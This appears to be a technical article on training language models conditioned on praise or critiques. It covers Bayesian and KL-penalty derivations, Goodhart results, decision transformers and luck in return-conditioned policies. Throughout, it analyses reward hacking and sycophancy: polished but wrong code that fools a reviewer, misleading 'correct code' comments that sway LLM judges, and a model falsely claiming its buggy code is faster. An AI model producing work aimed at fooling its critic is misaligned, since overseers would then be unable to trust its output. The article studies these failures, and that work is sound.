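# Conditioning language models on ideal praise: do they learn the task or the critic's tastes?

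## What it means to ask a model for work that would be praised

Conditioning on praise is a way of training and using a language model. During training, the model reads a judgement of how good an output was and learns to produce that output. Later, a user supplies a glowing judgement of work that doesn't exist yet, and the model writes something to match it. Bad outputs are useful in training too, because they show the model what gets a bad review. It is an open question whether the model learns to do the task well or learns what pleases the judge.

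Suppose someone asks a model that writes short Python functions for one that returns the median of a list of numbers. The model is the *policy*. Given a request, it assigns a probability to every possible function and draws its output from that distribution. A reviewer, the *critic*, reads the function but cannot run it, and writes a comment, the *critique*. The critic can be a person, another language model or a reward model (a network that outputs a score). After the reviewer has commented on a few thousand functions, the model is trained on examples that each contain the request, the critique and the function, in that order. The *reference policy* is the model as it was when it wrote those functions. After training, someone asks for a new function and puts the words "the reviewer would call this flawless" where the critique would go. Those words are the *condition*.

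The reviewer cannot run the code, and a reader may well miss a fault that a single test would expose. For example, one median function sorts the list and, when the length is even, averages the two middle values. Another has a neat description at the top, well-chosen names and a comment saying that it handles every edge case, but for the list 1, 2, 3, 4 it returns 3 instead of 2.5. *Task success* means how well an output does the job, measured without asking the critic. Here it is the share of tests the function passes.

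Reviewers of this kind are common. Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) point out in *Bias in the Loop* that developers use language models to judge code when they lack full tests or the time for human review. Such judges also increasingly rank candidate fixes inside automated coding systems. By contrast, the coding agent that Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) use as their working example in *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* runs the tests, reads the error messages and revises its patch, so its feedback comes from what the program did.

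### Two ways of asking

A user can request flawless code from a model trained on outputs paired with a reviewer's verdicts, or from an ordinary model without that training. For the ordinary model, the praise is one more instruction in the prompt, and it can only draw out abilities the model already has.

*Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared an off-the-shelf model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with the paper's own model, which was trained on answers paired with critiques. Each model was told which critique its answer should expect to receive, then tested on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems. The off-the-shelf model solved 76.2% of the problems when the critique was all praise and 77.4% when the critique called the answer incoherent and incomplete. The trained model solved 68.5% with the praise and 17.1% with the negative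 critique, so the condition affected it far more. The trained model scored lower even with praise, and the two models had different training histories, so the comparison mainly shows how sensitive each was to the condition. A model that doesn't write a bad answer when asked may still be able to recognise one.

Prompting alone can do more than that result suggests. In *Introspective X Training*, Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave an ordinary model a choice of opening lines, including none, and measured its average score over eight benchmarks. The average was 46.8 when the choices were short quality labels such as "high", and 49.6 when they were full sentences describing excellent work. A model that had trained with critiques placed in front of its mathematics and code documents reached 55.7. On HumanEval, a test of writing Python functions, the three scores were 37.2, 46.0 and 54.9. The gain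 from prompting was uneven (on MBPP, another coding test, the sentences did worse than the labels), but on average a description of good work helped a model that had never trained on one, and training on critiques helped more.

Feedback on an attempt the model has already made works differently. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026), the model first answers a question and then receives feedback, such as an error report that a certain line divided by zero. The same model then uses the report to reassess its original answer word by word, and training moves the policy towards the reassessment. The error report contains facts about the problem, whereas the word "flawless" contains none. If conditioning on "flawless" improves the code, the improvement has to come from what the model already associates with the word.

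### Three things the model might have learned

Suppose the trained model writes better functions than it did before when asked for flawless code. One explanation is that it learned to succeed at the task. Most of the functions that earned "flawless" worked, and the model learned what they had in common, such as sorting the list first and handling even lengths. On this explanation, the reviewer's praise was an imperfect sign of correctness, and the model learned to write correct code. It would still write working functions if a test suite replaced the reviewer.

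The model may instead have learned the *critic's tastes*, meaning features that improve the verdict without improving task success. The reviewer may like long descriptive names, a paragraph of documentation and a confident tone. A model that learned these preferences would produce the well-presented function that wrongly returns 3, and the reviewer would praise it.

The remaining possibility is that the model learned little from this reviewer. Pretraining, the first stage of training, uses an enormous body of text that includes code reviews, forum answers with their votes, and textbook solutions. It gives the model a general idea of what praised code looks like. Training on pairs of functions and critiques may have taught the model only to apply that idea when it sees praise in the critique's place. A reviewer with unusual tastes would provide a test. If this reviewer marked code down for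 having documentation, a model that had learned the reviewer's tastes would leave documentation out when asked for flawless code, while a model using its general idea would still include it.

The three can mix. A model might rely on real competence for easy functions and fall back on appearances for hard ones, so there is reason to ask how much of each is present and on which problems.

Most training data cannot show whether a model has learned the task or the reviewer's tastes. Suppose the reviewer has judged 1,000 functions. 600 of them work, have documentation and received "flawless", while the other 400 fail, have no documentation and received "poor". Training only raises the probability that the policy gives each function after its critique. A policy that connects "flawless" with working code and a policy that connects it with documented code both favour the same 600 functions. So does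 a policy with a general idea of good code, since good code usually works and has documentation. The three policies will also behave alike on new problems of the same difficulty. They will differ when a problem is too hard for the model to get right but the code is still easy to document.

The experiment by Luo and colleagues comes close to this situation. They gave their critic, the small language model GPT-5-nano, the reference answer to each problem and told it to judge correctness against that answer. For the first stage of training, they also picked one right and one wrong answer to each problem. Praise therefore went largely to right answers by design, and a score of 68.5% under praise fits all three explanations. The critic's tastes could still affect its praise, because it judged clarity, completeness and rigour without the reference answer.

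Adding training examples where praise and success disagree does not help the model learn the task rather than the reviewer's tastes. If 50 of the 600 functions the reviewer called flawless fail their tests, nothing in the training pairs marks those 50 as mistakes. Training therefore makes functions like them more probable under "flawless", as it does for the other 550. Wherever the reviewer and the tests disagree, training uses the reviewer's verdict. Disagreements are informative when they are held out of training and used to check whether the model's output follows the reviewer or the tests.

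### Tastes in the condition and tastes behind it

A *stated taste* is a taste named in the condition. One of the praising critiques that Luo and colleagues used called for "concise and coherent reasoning", so a model that answers briefly under that condition is following instructions. In the running example, "flawless and thoroughly documented" states a taste for documentation. A user who does not want documentation can delete the last three words. Whether brevity or documentation counts as a taste depends on the job. If the user needs a short answer, brevity is part of task success.

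An *unstated bias* affects the critic's verdict, but the critique doesn't mention it. For example, a reviewer calls code "flawless" and believes the word describes its logic, when a reassuring comment at the top of the file tipped the decision. The user can't remove this bias by deleting words from the requested praise, because the reviewer called functions with such comments "flawless" more often than they deserved, and a model trained on the pairs of code and critiques may have learned the connection.

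Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) measured this kind of bias in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*. They collected correct and incorrect solutions to beginners' programming contests, 200 of each in each of five languages, removed all comments and asked language models to judge correctness by reading alone. They then put the comment "correct code" at the top of each program. The share of incorrect Python programs recognised as incorrect fell from 63.1% to 51.0% for GPT-4o and from 80.7% to 65.3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both models also accepted more of the correct programs, so a test using only correct code would have made the comment look like an improvement. Judges remained susceptible to such cues even when asked to write test cases before scoring.

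Those judges are old, and the size of the effect may differ in current models, but more recent work suggests that the general problem persists. Zhao and colleagues kept the code fixed and changed the judge's instructions one cue at a time. Adding distracting material lowered a GPT-based judge's accuracy at choosing the better of two sets of unit tests from 77.5% to 62.5%. This is evidence that verdicts on code are easy to change. It is weaker evidence about what a policy could learn to exploit, because a policy that writes only the code can add a comment at the top of the file but can't change the judge's instructions.

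Two further terms describe what can go wrong when a model tries too hard to please its critic. *Sycophancy* is telling people what they want to hear at the expense of truth or usefulness. If the reviewer is convinced that Python's built-in sorting is slow, a sycophantic model writes its own buggy sorting routine and claims it is much faster. Tayal and colleagues warn of a related danger: models trained on full critiques may learn to follow a critique even when it is wrong. *Overoptimisation* is optimising a measure so far that it keeps rising while the thing it stood for falls. The reviewer might call 60% of the functions flawless at first and 95% after several rounds of review and retraining, while the share that pass the tests goes down. This can happen even if the reviewer has no mistaken belief about sorting, as long as the verdicts and the test results differ somewhere and training keeps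 optimising for the verdicts.

### From target scores to written critiques

The idea began in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards for its actions, and the first conditions were numbers. In December 2019, Kumar, Peng and Levine observed in *Reward-Conditioned Policies* that actions with a mediocre result are correct examples for a policy meant to get a mediocre result, so ordinary supervised training could use all of a system's experience. They also conceded that their method remained significantly behind the best reinforcement learning of the time. That same month, Schmidhuber proposed in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down* giving the system rewards as commands, such as "get so much reward within so much time". A companion paper, *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (2019), reported the first experiments. In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and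 colleagues (2021) applied the approach to the transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, by giving it a desired total reward and having it predict the actions. Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel (2023) replaced the numbers with words in *Chain of Hindsight Aligns Language Models with Feedback*. They turned human ratings into labels such as "Good" and "Bad", trained a language model on answers with their labels, and then prompted it with "Good". Their labels came from fixed templates, although they noted that free-form comments from people would also work in principle. According to Tayal and colleagues, other early work on written feedback used the critique to get a better answer, then discarded the critique before training. In 2025 Luo and colleagues kept the full critique and used it as the condition, and in 2026 Cui and colleagues used critiques and quality labels in pretraining,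 with models of 7.5 to 12 billion parameters.

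## What conditioning on praise selects

If training goes perfectly, the model reproduces the pattern in its data exactly. Bayes' rule, which revises a probability given evidence, then determines what the model writes when someone asks for "flawless" code. The evidence is that the reviewer called the code "flawless".

Write x for the request, o for an output and c⁺ for the praise. The reference policy produces the output with probability π₀(o | x). The critic reads it and responds with the praise with probability p(c⁺ | x, o). The chance that both happen is the product of the two. Among all the training examples that carry the praise, output o therefore has the share

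π₁(o | x) = π₀(o | x) × p(c⁺ | x, o) / p(c⁺ | x)

The divisor, p(c⁺ | x), is how often the praise occurs across all outputs, and it makes the shares add up to one. Luo and colleagues train a model, which they call a feedback-conditional policy, to match this distribution. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022) reached the same form for policies that condition on total reward in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*

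The formula has one factor for what the reference policy tends to write and one for how the critic responds, but none for task success. Conditioning on praise makes a working function more likely relative to a broken one only if the critic is more likely to praise the working one. If the critic is equally likely to praise both, the ratio of their probabilities is the same as under the reference policy. An output that the reference policy would never write keeps a probability of zero, no matter how likely the critic would be to praise it.

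A complete test suite returns "passes" for every working function and no others. If the critic is such a test suite, conditioning on "passes" removes the broken functions and leaves the relative proportions of the working ones unchanged. Accuracy is then 100% on any problem the reference policy sometimes solves.

The factor p(c⁺ | x, o) is also the probability of the exact verdict c⁺, not of any verdict at least as good. If the reviewer calls good functions "correct and clear" and excellent ones "flawless", conditioning on "correct and clear" steers the model away from the excellent ones. Zhou and Levine (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Guidance* that the same happens with numerical targets, where a policy conditioned on a given value favours actions that match it over better ones.

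### The same target as reward maximisation

The more familiar way to train on judgements is reinforcement learning against a reward. The policy produces outputs, a reward function r scores them, and training raises the average score while charging the policy for drifting from where it started. The charge is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = the average, over outputs drawn from π, of log [π(o | x) / π₀(o | x)]

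With base-2 logarithms, the distance between policies is measured in bits. A policy is one bit away from the reference policy if it drops outputs that make up half of the reference policy's probability and doubles the probability of the rest. The distance is infinite if the policy can write something the reference policy never would.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) showed in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that RL with a KL penalty is equivalent to a Bayesian update. With a penalty of weight β, the best policy is proportional to π₀(o) × exp(r(o)/β), where the reference policy π₀ acts as the prior and the reward r acts as the evidence. If the reward is log p(c⁺ | x, o) and β is 1, this becomes π₀(o) × p(c⁺ | x, o), which is the formula for conditioning on praise.

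The proof is short. The quantity to maximise is

average of log p(c⁺ | x, o) − KL(π ‖ π₀)

Both terms are averages over the policy's own outputs, so they combine into the average of log [π₀(o | x) × p(c⁺ | x, o) / π(o | x)]. By Bayes' rule, the numerator equals π₁(o | x) × p(c⁺ | x), so the average is log p(c⁺ | x) − KL(π ‖ π₁). The first term does not depend on the policy, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when π equals π₁. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same argument for any reward.

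The equivalence above is part of Luo and colleagues' own derivation, so the ideal version of their method maximises a reward, namely the log-probability of praise. Yet they present conditioning on critiques as a way to avoid reward hacking, which means earning a high reward by exploiting its faults. If conditioning is safer in practice, the reason must be the fixed weight on the KL penalty, the detail of the critiques, or the ways real training falls short of the ideal.

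Without the penalty, Korbak and colleagues note, a policy that maximises reward puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring output, even if the reward is perfect. Conditioning keeps a spread of outputs. The penalty's weight also determines how much the policy updates on the evidence. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes a strong penalty as giving a modest update, and a very weak one as giving an update that takes the evidence as absolute truth.

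Korbak and colleagues distinguish choosing a target that misses what people wanted from failing to reach the target. Reinforcement learning and training on critiques have the same target but measure distance from it in opposite directions. Reinforcement learning minimises KL(π ‖ π₁), which penalises the policy for producing outputs the target excludes. Luo and colleagues minimise KL(π₁ ‖ π), which penalises it for leaving out outputs the target includes. A model too small to match the target will therefore miss it differently under the two methods. If the reviewer's praise is misplaced, though, the target itself is wrong for both methods.

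### How hard the condition can push

Rearranging the Bayes formula gives the factor by which conditioning multiplies an output's probability: p(c⁺ | x, o) / p(c⁺ | x). The top is a probability and can't exceed 1, so no output becomes more than 1 / p(c⁺ | x) times as likely as before. Taking logarithms and averaging gives

KL(π₁ ‖ π₀) ≤ −log p(c⁺ | x)

If the reviewer calls 39% of functions flawless, conditioning on that praise can make a function at most 2.6 times as likely and move the policy at most 1.4 bits. If the praise goes to one function in 1,000, the limits are 1,000 times and about 10 bits. The policy reaches the limit when the reviewer is perfectly consistent, meaning each function either always or never earns the praise.

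Conditioning on rarer praise can therefore select more strongly for whatever earns that praise. Suppose one function in 1,000 is exceptional and always earns "the best I have seen". Another four in 1,000 open with a comment falsely crediting a famous programmer, and they earn the same words half the time. No other functions earn them. A model conditioned on that praise then writes two functions with the false credit for every exceptional one, although it almost never wrote either kind before.

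The cap also gives some protection. *Quantilizers*, which sample from the best-scoring fraction of ordinary outputs instead of taking the very best, similarly limit how much more likely any action can become. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, an Alignment Forum post, recommends this kind of cap because it limits the effect of errors in the score. One round of conditioning on praise has such a cap built in, so with praise at 39%, a dangerous kind of output that made up 0.1% of the reference policy's writing can't exceed 0.26%.

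For written critiques the limit can be very loose, because any exact sentence is rare. Suppose the reviewer has 1,000 ways of saying "flawless" and picks one at random. Each wording is then 1,000 times rarer than the praise as a whole, which raises the limit by about 10 bits. The policy doesn't move any further, because the factor of 1,000 is the same for every function and cancels. To estimate the pressure, one should count how often praise with that meaning occurs, not how often the exact sentence does.

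### Four types of function

A small example shows how task success and the critic's tastes can conflict. Each function either works or fails, and is either plain or polished, meaning that it has neat documentation, good names and a confident tone. The reviewer spots faults well in plain code but poorly in polished code, and even praises polished code that is wrong slightly more than polished code that works. That could happen if the working version needs an awkward branch for lists of even length and the broken version reads more smoothly without it.

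| Type of function | Share before | Chance of "flawless" | Product | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, plain | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.308 |
| Correct, polished | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.205 |
| Wrong, plain | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.051 |
| Wrong, polished | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.17 | 0.436 |

The products add up to 0.39, which is how often the reviewer says "flawless". Dividing each product by 0.39 gives the last column. Conditioning on "flawless" raises accuracy from 40% to 51% and the polished share from 30% to 64%, so it improves the code's appearance much more than its accuracy.

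Accuracy rises here because the reviewer praises 50% of the correct functions and only 32% of the wrong ones. In general, conditioning on praise multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the ratio of those two rates. Any critic that praises correct work more often than wrong work will therefore raise accuracy in the first round, even if it also has strong tastes. Frans, Park and colleagues (2025) prove a related guarantee for control problems in *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator*. They show that multiplying a reference policy by any increasing function of an action's estimated advantage gives a policy at least as good. This guarantee applies to the quantity that the advantage measures, so if that quantity is praise, it covers praise and not necessarily accuracy.

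The formula applies to each request separately, so the balance between selecting for correctness and selecting for appearance changes with difficulty. Suppose the same reviewer judges answers to a problem that the reference policy solves only 5% of the time, with shares of 0.04, 0.01, 0.65 and 0.30 in the order of the table. Conditioning on praise raises accuracy to just under 8% and the polished share from 31% to 84%. It selects mostly for appearance because there is little correct code to select.

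### Repeated rounds

Luo and colleagues follow the first stage of training with *bootstrapping*. The model writes under a praise condition, the critic judges the new outputs, and the model trains on them. In an ideal version with one fixed condition, each round applies the Bayes formula again, with the latest policy in place of the reference policy. The second round multiplies by the critic's factor a second time, and after t rounds, counting the initial training as the first,

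πₜ(o | x) is proportional to π₀(o | x) × p(c⁺ | x, o)ᵗ

In terms of reward maximisation, the reward stays the same and the weight on the KL penalty falls to 1/t, so in the third round it is a third of what it was in the first. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, found the same correspondence in image generators that train on pictures their users have picked. The correspondence becomes exact as the number of pictures a user chooses from grows without limit.

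The next table shows three rounds of the example, first with the original reviewer and then with one who calls wrong but polished code "flawless" 40% of the time instead of 85%. Round 0 is the reference policy.

| Round | Accuracy (0.85) | Polished (0.85) | Earning praise (0.85) | Accuracy (0.40) | Polished (0.40) | Earning praise (0.40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 30% | 39% | 40% | 30% | 30% |
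| 1 | 51% | 64% | 66% | 67% | 53% | 48% |
| 2 | 43% | 81% | 75% | 77% | 66% | 57% |
| 3 | 36% | 90% | 79% | 85% | 77% | 65% |

With the original reviewer, accuracy improves once and then falls below where it began, but with the other reviewer it keeps improving. Polish and praise rise in both cases, so someone tracking only those could not tell the cases apart.

In the long run, the type with the highest chance of praise dominates, because repeated multiplication favours it over all others. For the original reviewer, that type is wrong, polished code, at 0.85 against 0.80. Accuracy is therefore heading for zero, but the advantage is so small that it is still 21% after ten rounds. For the other reviewer, the dominant type is correct, polished code.

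Whether praise indicates correctness also depends on the mix of outputs, which changes over a few rounds of training. At the start, the largest group is functions that are both wrong and plain. The reviewer almost never praises these, so praise is a good sign of correctness. One round of training nearly eliminates that group. The wrong functions that remain are mostly polished, and the reviewer now praises 77% of the wrong functions and 56% of the correct ones. Praised functions are therefore more likely to be wrong than unpraised ones, even though the reviewer hasn't changed, because the policy has mostly stopped making the mistakes the reviewer could catch.

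For that reason, it isn't enough for the most praised type to be correct. If we lower the 0.85 to 0.79, just under the figure for correct, polished code, accuracy still approaches 100% eventually, but it first drops to 36% by the seventh round and doesn't return to 40% until the twenty-third. A run stopped after five or ten rounds would therefore look like a failure.

By contrast, the rise in praise is guaranteed under Ferbach and colleagues' model of picking. They prove that the average of the exponentiated reward rises each round by at least an amount proportional to its variance. When the reward is the log-probability of praise, the exponentiated reward is the probability of praise. The rise slows as the outputs become alike in how much praise they receive. Given enough rounds, the process converges to producing only the highest-reward outputs that the starting model could already produce.

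Ferbach and colleagues also study mixing reference data back in at every round as a remedy. They prove that the policy then stays within a bounded distance of the reference, while the reward still ends up above its starting level. When applied to the four types with the original reviewer, a half-and-half mixture prevents the collapse but produces no lasting gain in accuracy. Accuracy peaks at 46% in the first round and settles at about 40%, with 57% of functions earning praise.

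Instead of running extra rounds, Frans and colleagues raise the power on the critic's factor when the policy is used, with a single trained network. They compare the network's conditioned and unconditioned predictions and exaggerate the difference by a chosen weight w. In the ideal case, this multiplies the reference policy by the conditioning factor to the power w. A weight of 3 would then produce the table's results for round 3 without any new critiques. In their control tasks, increasing the weight improved results up to a point and then made them worse.

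In practice, bootstrapping departs from the formula because Luo and colleagues draw the condition from a pool of praising critiques. Each new round starts from a mixture of policies conditioned on different praise, so the factors for those critiques are mixed too. A taste that many critiques share can still build up, and in their experiments praise for conciseness made the answers shorter round after round.

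### Errors with heavy and light tails

The four-type example has only four possible levels of praise. Other theoretical work treats the critic's impression as a number that can take any value, and examines what happens when one selects for very high values. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the measured score as U = V + X, where V is the output's true value and X is the measurement error. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. One of their models of optimisation keeps only the outputs whose score exceeds a threshold, then raises the threshold. A critic does the same thing when it keeps raising how good an output must seem to earn praise.

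The result depends on the tails of the error, meaning how quickly extreme errors become rare. In a *heavy-tailed* distribution, such as that of incomes, extreme values thin out more slowly than any exponential curve. *Light-tailed* distributions, such as the normal distribution, almost never produce values far from the average.

For heavy-tailed errors, Kwa and colleagues assume that the true value V and the error X are independent, that V has a finite average, and that the error's tail is heavier than the value's by more than a factor proportional to the threshold. They also assume the error is subexponential, a slightly stronger condition than heavy-tailed. Then, as the threshold rises, the average true value of the selected outputs returns to the average without selection. A very high score nearly always comes from one enormous error attached to an ordinary output, because a slightly larger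 error is hardly any rarer.

The light-tailed result also assumes independence. If the error's tail falls faster than any exponential and the true value has no upper limit, the average true value grows without limit as the threshold rises. High scores then tend to come from both terms together, because neither can contribute a very large amount alone.

Kwa and colleagues prove two results about reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. First, when the score is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average score while staying arbitrarily close to the reference. It almost always behaves normally but very rarely produces an output with an extremely high score. If the true value is light-tailed, such a policy is worth no more than the reference. This result does not require the error to be independent of the value. Second, when the errors are light-tailed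 and independent of the value, loosening the penalty raises the true value without limit. This is because exp((V + X)/β) in Korbak and colleagues' formula splits into one factor for the value V and one for the error X, so if the two are independent, the error does not affect selection on the value.

The catastrophe under a KL penalty can't occur when the reward is the log-probability of a fixed piece of praise, because a log-probability never exceeds 0 and so no output can receive an extremely high reward. Kwa and colleagues list a bounded reward as a remedy in *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*. Numerical ratings with no upper limit are more vulnerable, and the paper raises the possibility that a human or a model could be manipulated into writing down an extremely high number.

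The assumption that a score's error is independent of the true value is the one least likely to hold for a critic reading code. In the four-type example, polish doubles a correct function's chance of praise and multiplies a wrong function's chance by 17, so the size of the reviewer's error depends on whether the code works. This dependence also explains how selecting on praise could lower accuracy. Selecting on a score with independent error may not help, but it can't lower the average true value.

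Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the light-tailed result fails solely because the error depends on the true value. The true value has a normal distribution with variance 1. The measurement is exact for outputs with values outside the range −1 to 1, and has a normal error with variance 4 for outputs inside it. The error averages zero at every value, yet very high scores come almost entirely from outputs inside the range that happen to have large positive errors. The paper says the average value of the selected outputs approaches 0 as the score threshold rises. Calculating the limit from the densities gives 1, because outputs with values near 1 need slightly smaller errors to reach a given score. With either limit, harder selection eventually stops raising the average value.

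El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, where further optimisation doesn't help the goal, from a strong form, where it harms the goal. They prove that which form applies depends on the tail of the error distribution. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that goal and error are independent. When the two are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error, selecting for a high score keeps raising the goal, whatever the correlation between them. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's heavy-tailed example, the error tends to be largest where the goal is smallest, and selection drives the goal to its minimum.

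Kwa and colleagues tested which case applied to two open reward models of the time. They used the larger one, Starling 7B-alpha, to score 16,000 texts from a chat model, and the scores looked roughly normally distributed. They then searched for texts with unusually high scores. If the chat model had written the best text they found 1% of the time, it would have moved about 19 bits from its starting point, and its average score would have risen by only 0.026. This is evidence against heavy tails in those models, though the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts and the models are now old. Other researchers had still measured overoptimisation in reward models, so Kwa and colleagues suspect that dependence between error and value is responsible. The four-type example fails because of the same dependence, even though it has no tails.

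### Praise that never occurred

These results apply only to praise that the critic sometimes gives. If the reviewer never wrote "flawless in every respect" about any output, then p(c⁺ | x) is zero and the formula divides zero by zero. Luo and colleagues state that their training objective determines the policy only for critiques that can occur in the data. A model that fits its training data perfectly could write anything when conditioned on any other critique.

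Even when praise still occurs in the data, rare praise permits strong selection but supplies few examples to learn from. Among 10,000 functions, praise that occurs once in 1,000 gives ten examples. For policies that condition on total reward, Brandfonbrener and colleagues bound the loss that comes from imperfect training. The bound is inversely proportional to how often the requested reward occurs in the data, so it is ten times larger for a reward that is ten times rarer.

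Setting a numerical target too high can make a model's outputs worse. *Reward-Directed Conditional Diffusion* (2023), a theoretical study of such targets, splits the shortfall from the target into an error in estimating the reward, an error in imitating the data, and an error from outputs that leave the region the data covers. *Diffusion Model for Data-Driven Black-Box Optimization* (2024) reports that, for a simulated hopping robot with a highest possible reward of 400, raising the requested reward beyond 320 lowered the reward achieved. In the same work, higher targets made generated images more colourful and vivid, but past some point their quality fell. Zhou and Levine likewise warn that a target far above anything in the data can produce bad actions.

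Language models may extrapolate better from verbal feedback than from numerical scores. Luo and colleagues compare them to image generators, which can draw a banana surfing on the ocean after seeing bananas and surfers only in separate pictures. They hope that a language model can combine critiques in the same way. A model that has seen "correct but untidy" and "tidy but wrong" might then know what to write for "correct and tidy", even if no function it saw was described that way.

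One natural way to combine the two conditions is to multiply the reference policy by the probability that the reviewer calls the code correct and by the probability that the reviewer calls it tidy. This gives the right answer if, for any given function, the two verdicts are independent. It also keeps the errors in each verdict. If the reviewer is too ready to call tidy code correct, the combined condition favours tidy code twice. Training doesn't force the model to multiply, and the model may instead use the general idea of "correct and tidy" code that it learned in pretraining.

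## Policies conditioned on a target score

Researchers have developed more theory and run more tests on *return-conditioned policies*, which condition on total reward, than on models conditioned on written critiques. The total reward corresponds to the critique, and the environment, such as a game or a robot simulation, corresponds to the critic.

### How a decision transformer works

An *episode* is one attempt at a task, such as one game. At each step the policy observes a state, takes an action and receives a reward. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over the episode, and the *return-to-go* at a given step is the part of that sum still to come. In an episode with rewards of 2, 0 and 3, the returns-to-go are 5, 3 and 3.

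Chen and colleagues write each episode as one long sequence: return-to-go, state, action, then the next return-to-go, state and action, and so on. They use returns-to-go instead of the rewards themselves because the model has to choose actions according to the reward the user wants in future, not the reward it has already collected. The transformer reads the most recent steps (30 of them in most of the Atari games) and predicts the action that the recorded player took. When the actions are separate choices, such as joystick moves, training minimises

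−average of log π(aₜ | recent returns-to-go, states and actions, up to R̂ₜ and sₜ)

where R̂ₜ, sₜ and aₜ are the return-to-go, state and action at step t. When the actions are continuous, such as the forces at a robot's joints, training minimises the squared difference between the predicted and the recorded action. Nothing in the loss favours good episodes over bad ones.

At test time, the user picks a target, say 5, and gives it to the model with the starting state. The model outputs an action. If the environment gives a reward of 2, the program subtracts it from the target, and the model outputs its next action with a target of 3. This continues until the episode ends.

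Chen and colleagues illustrate the idea with random walks on a small network of points, where each step taken before reaching the goal subtracts 1 from the return. None of the walks in the data were directed toward the goal, but some happened to reach it quickly from some point, and those have a high return-to-go. When conditioned on the highest possible return at each point, the model produces the shortest paths.

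The main comparison was with conservative Q-learning (CQL), then one of the strongest methods for learning from a fixed set of recorded episodes. CQL estimates the long-run value of each action and keeps its estimates low to avoid choosing actions that look good only because the data contains little evidence about them. On nine simulated walking and running tasks, where an expert scores 100, the decision transformer averaged 74.7 and CQL 63.9. On four Atari games, it roughly matched CQL in three but scored far lower in the fourth, Qbert, with 15 against CQL's 104. Later methods have surpassed these 2021 results.

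Two of the smaller experiments matter more for conditioning on praise. One is Chen and colleagues' test with delayed rewards, which is the closer analogy because a critic usually judges a finished piece of work. They gave the whole reward at the end of the episode. On one hopping-robot dataset, the decision transformer's score fell only from 107.6 to 107.3, while CQL's fell from 111.0 to 9.0.

The other experiment tested whether conditioning has any advantage over filtering the data. The researchers trained a plain imitator on only the top 10% of the data, ranked by return. Across eight robot datasets with plenty of data, it averaged 56.7, against 56.1 for the decision transformer. On Atari, where they used only 1% of the available recordings, the imitator scored 28.5 on the game Breakout and the decision transformer scored 267.5. So conditioning on a high return did about as well as copying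 the best episodes when data was plentiful, but when good episodes were scarce, it helped to train on the bad ones too.

### Luck that looks like skill

Conditioning on a return selects episodes by their outcome, and a good outcome can be due to luck. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) illustrates this with a one-step game that has three actions. One action always gives a reward of 1. The other two are gambles with negative average rewards. One of these gambles gives a reward of 1 half the time, but its losses are so large that its average is −2.5. The policy that collected the data chose each action a third of the time.

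Suppose a user asks for a reward of 1. In the data, the safe action produces that reward in 1/3 of all episodes, and the gamble produces it in half of 1/3, or 1/6. A third of the episodes that earned 1 are therefore gambles. A policy conditioned on a reward of 1 gambles a third of the time too, and its average reward is

1/3 × (−2.5) + 2/3 × 1 = −0.17

The policy could have scored 1 every time. More data would not help, because it already matches its data perfectly. As with the formula for praise, conditioning multiplies the gamble's probability by its chance of yielding 1, so the size of the loss when the gamble fails has no effect.

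Paster and colleagues prove which goals a policy conditioned on a goal can reach every time. They assume unlimited data, a perfect fit, a policy that remembers the whole episode so far, and a goal that sometimes occurs in the data. The policy then reaches the goal consistently if and only if learning that an episode reached it gives no extra information about how the environment responded to the actions. The goal "took the safe action" meets this condition, but "a reward of 1" does not, because learning that a gambler earned 1 reveals that the gamble paid off. An earlier draft of the proof considered only the latest state and action, but another research group found a counterexample, so the corrected theorem requires the full history.

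The paper's own method, ESPER, replaces each episode's return with an average from which the luck has gone. It has three phases:

1. A network sorts the episodes into clusters. A second network tries to use the cluster to predict how the environment will respond, and the first learns to make that impossible. The clusters must also help to predict the actions, because otherwise a single cluster containing everything would do.
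2. The method calculates the average return in each cluster.
3. A policy learns to predict actions from the state and the cluster's average.

In the gambling game, the clusters can be the three actions. Winning and losing gambles are then both labeled −2.5, so asking for a score of 1 produces only the safe action.

The researchers also built two harder tests. In Connect Four, the opponent plays perfectly except that it has a 20% chance of failing to block in the rightmost column. Half of the data comes from a near-perfect player and half from one that only stacks pieces on the right, relying on the opponent not to block. In a shortened version of the sliding-tile puzzle 2048, new tiles appear at random, and the player earns 1 for building a 128 tile. The table gives each method's best average return, where 1 is the maximum.

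| Task | Conditioning on return | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

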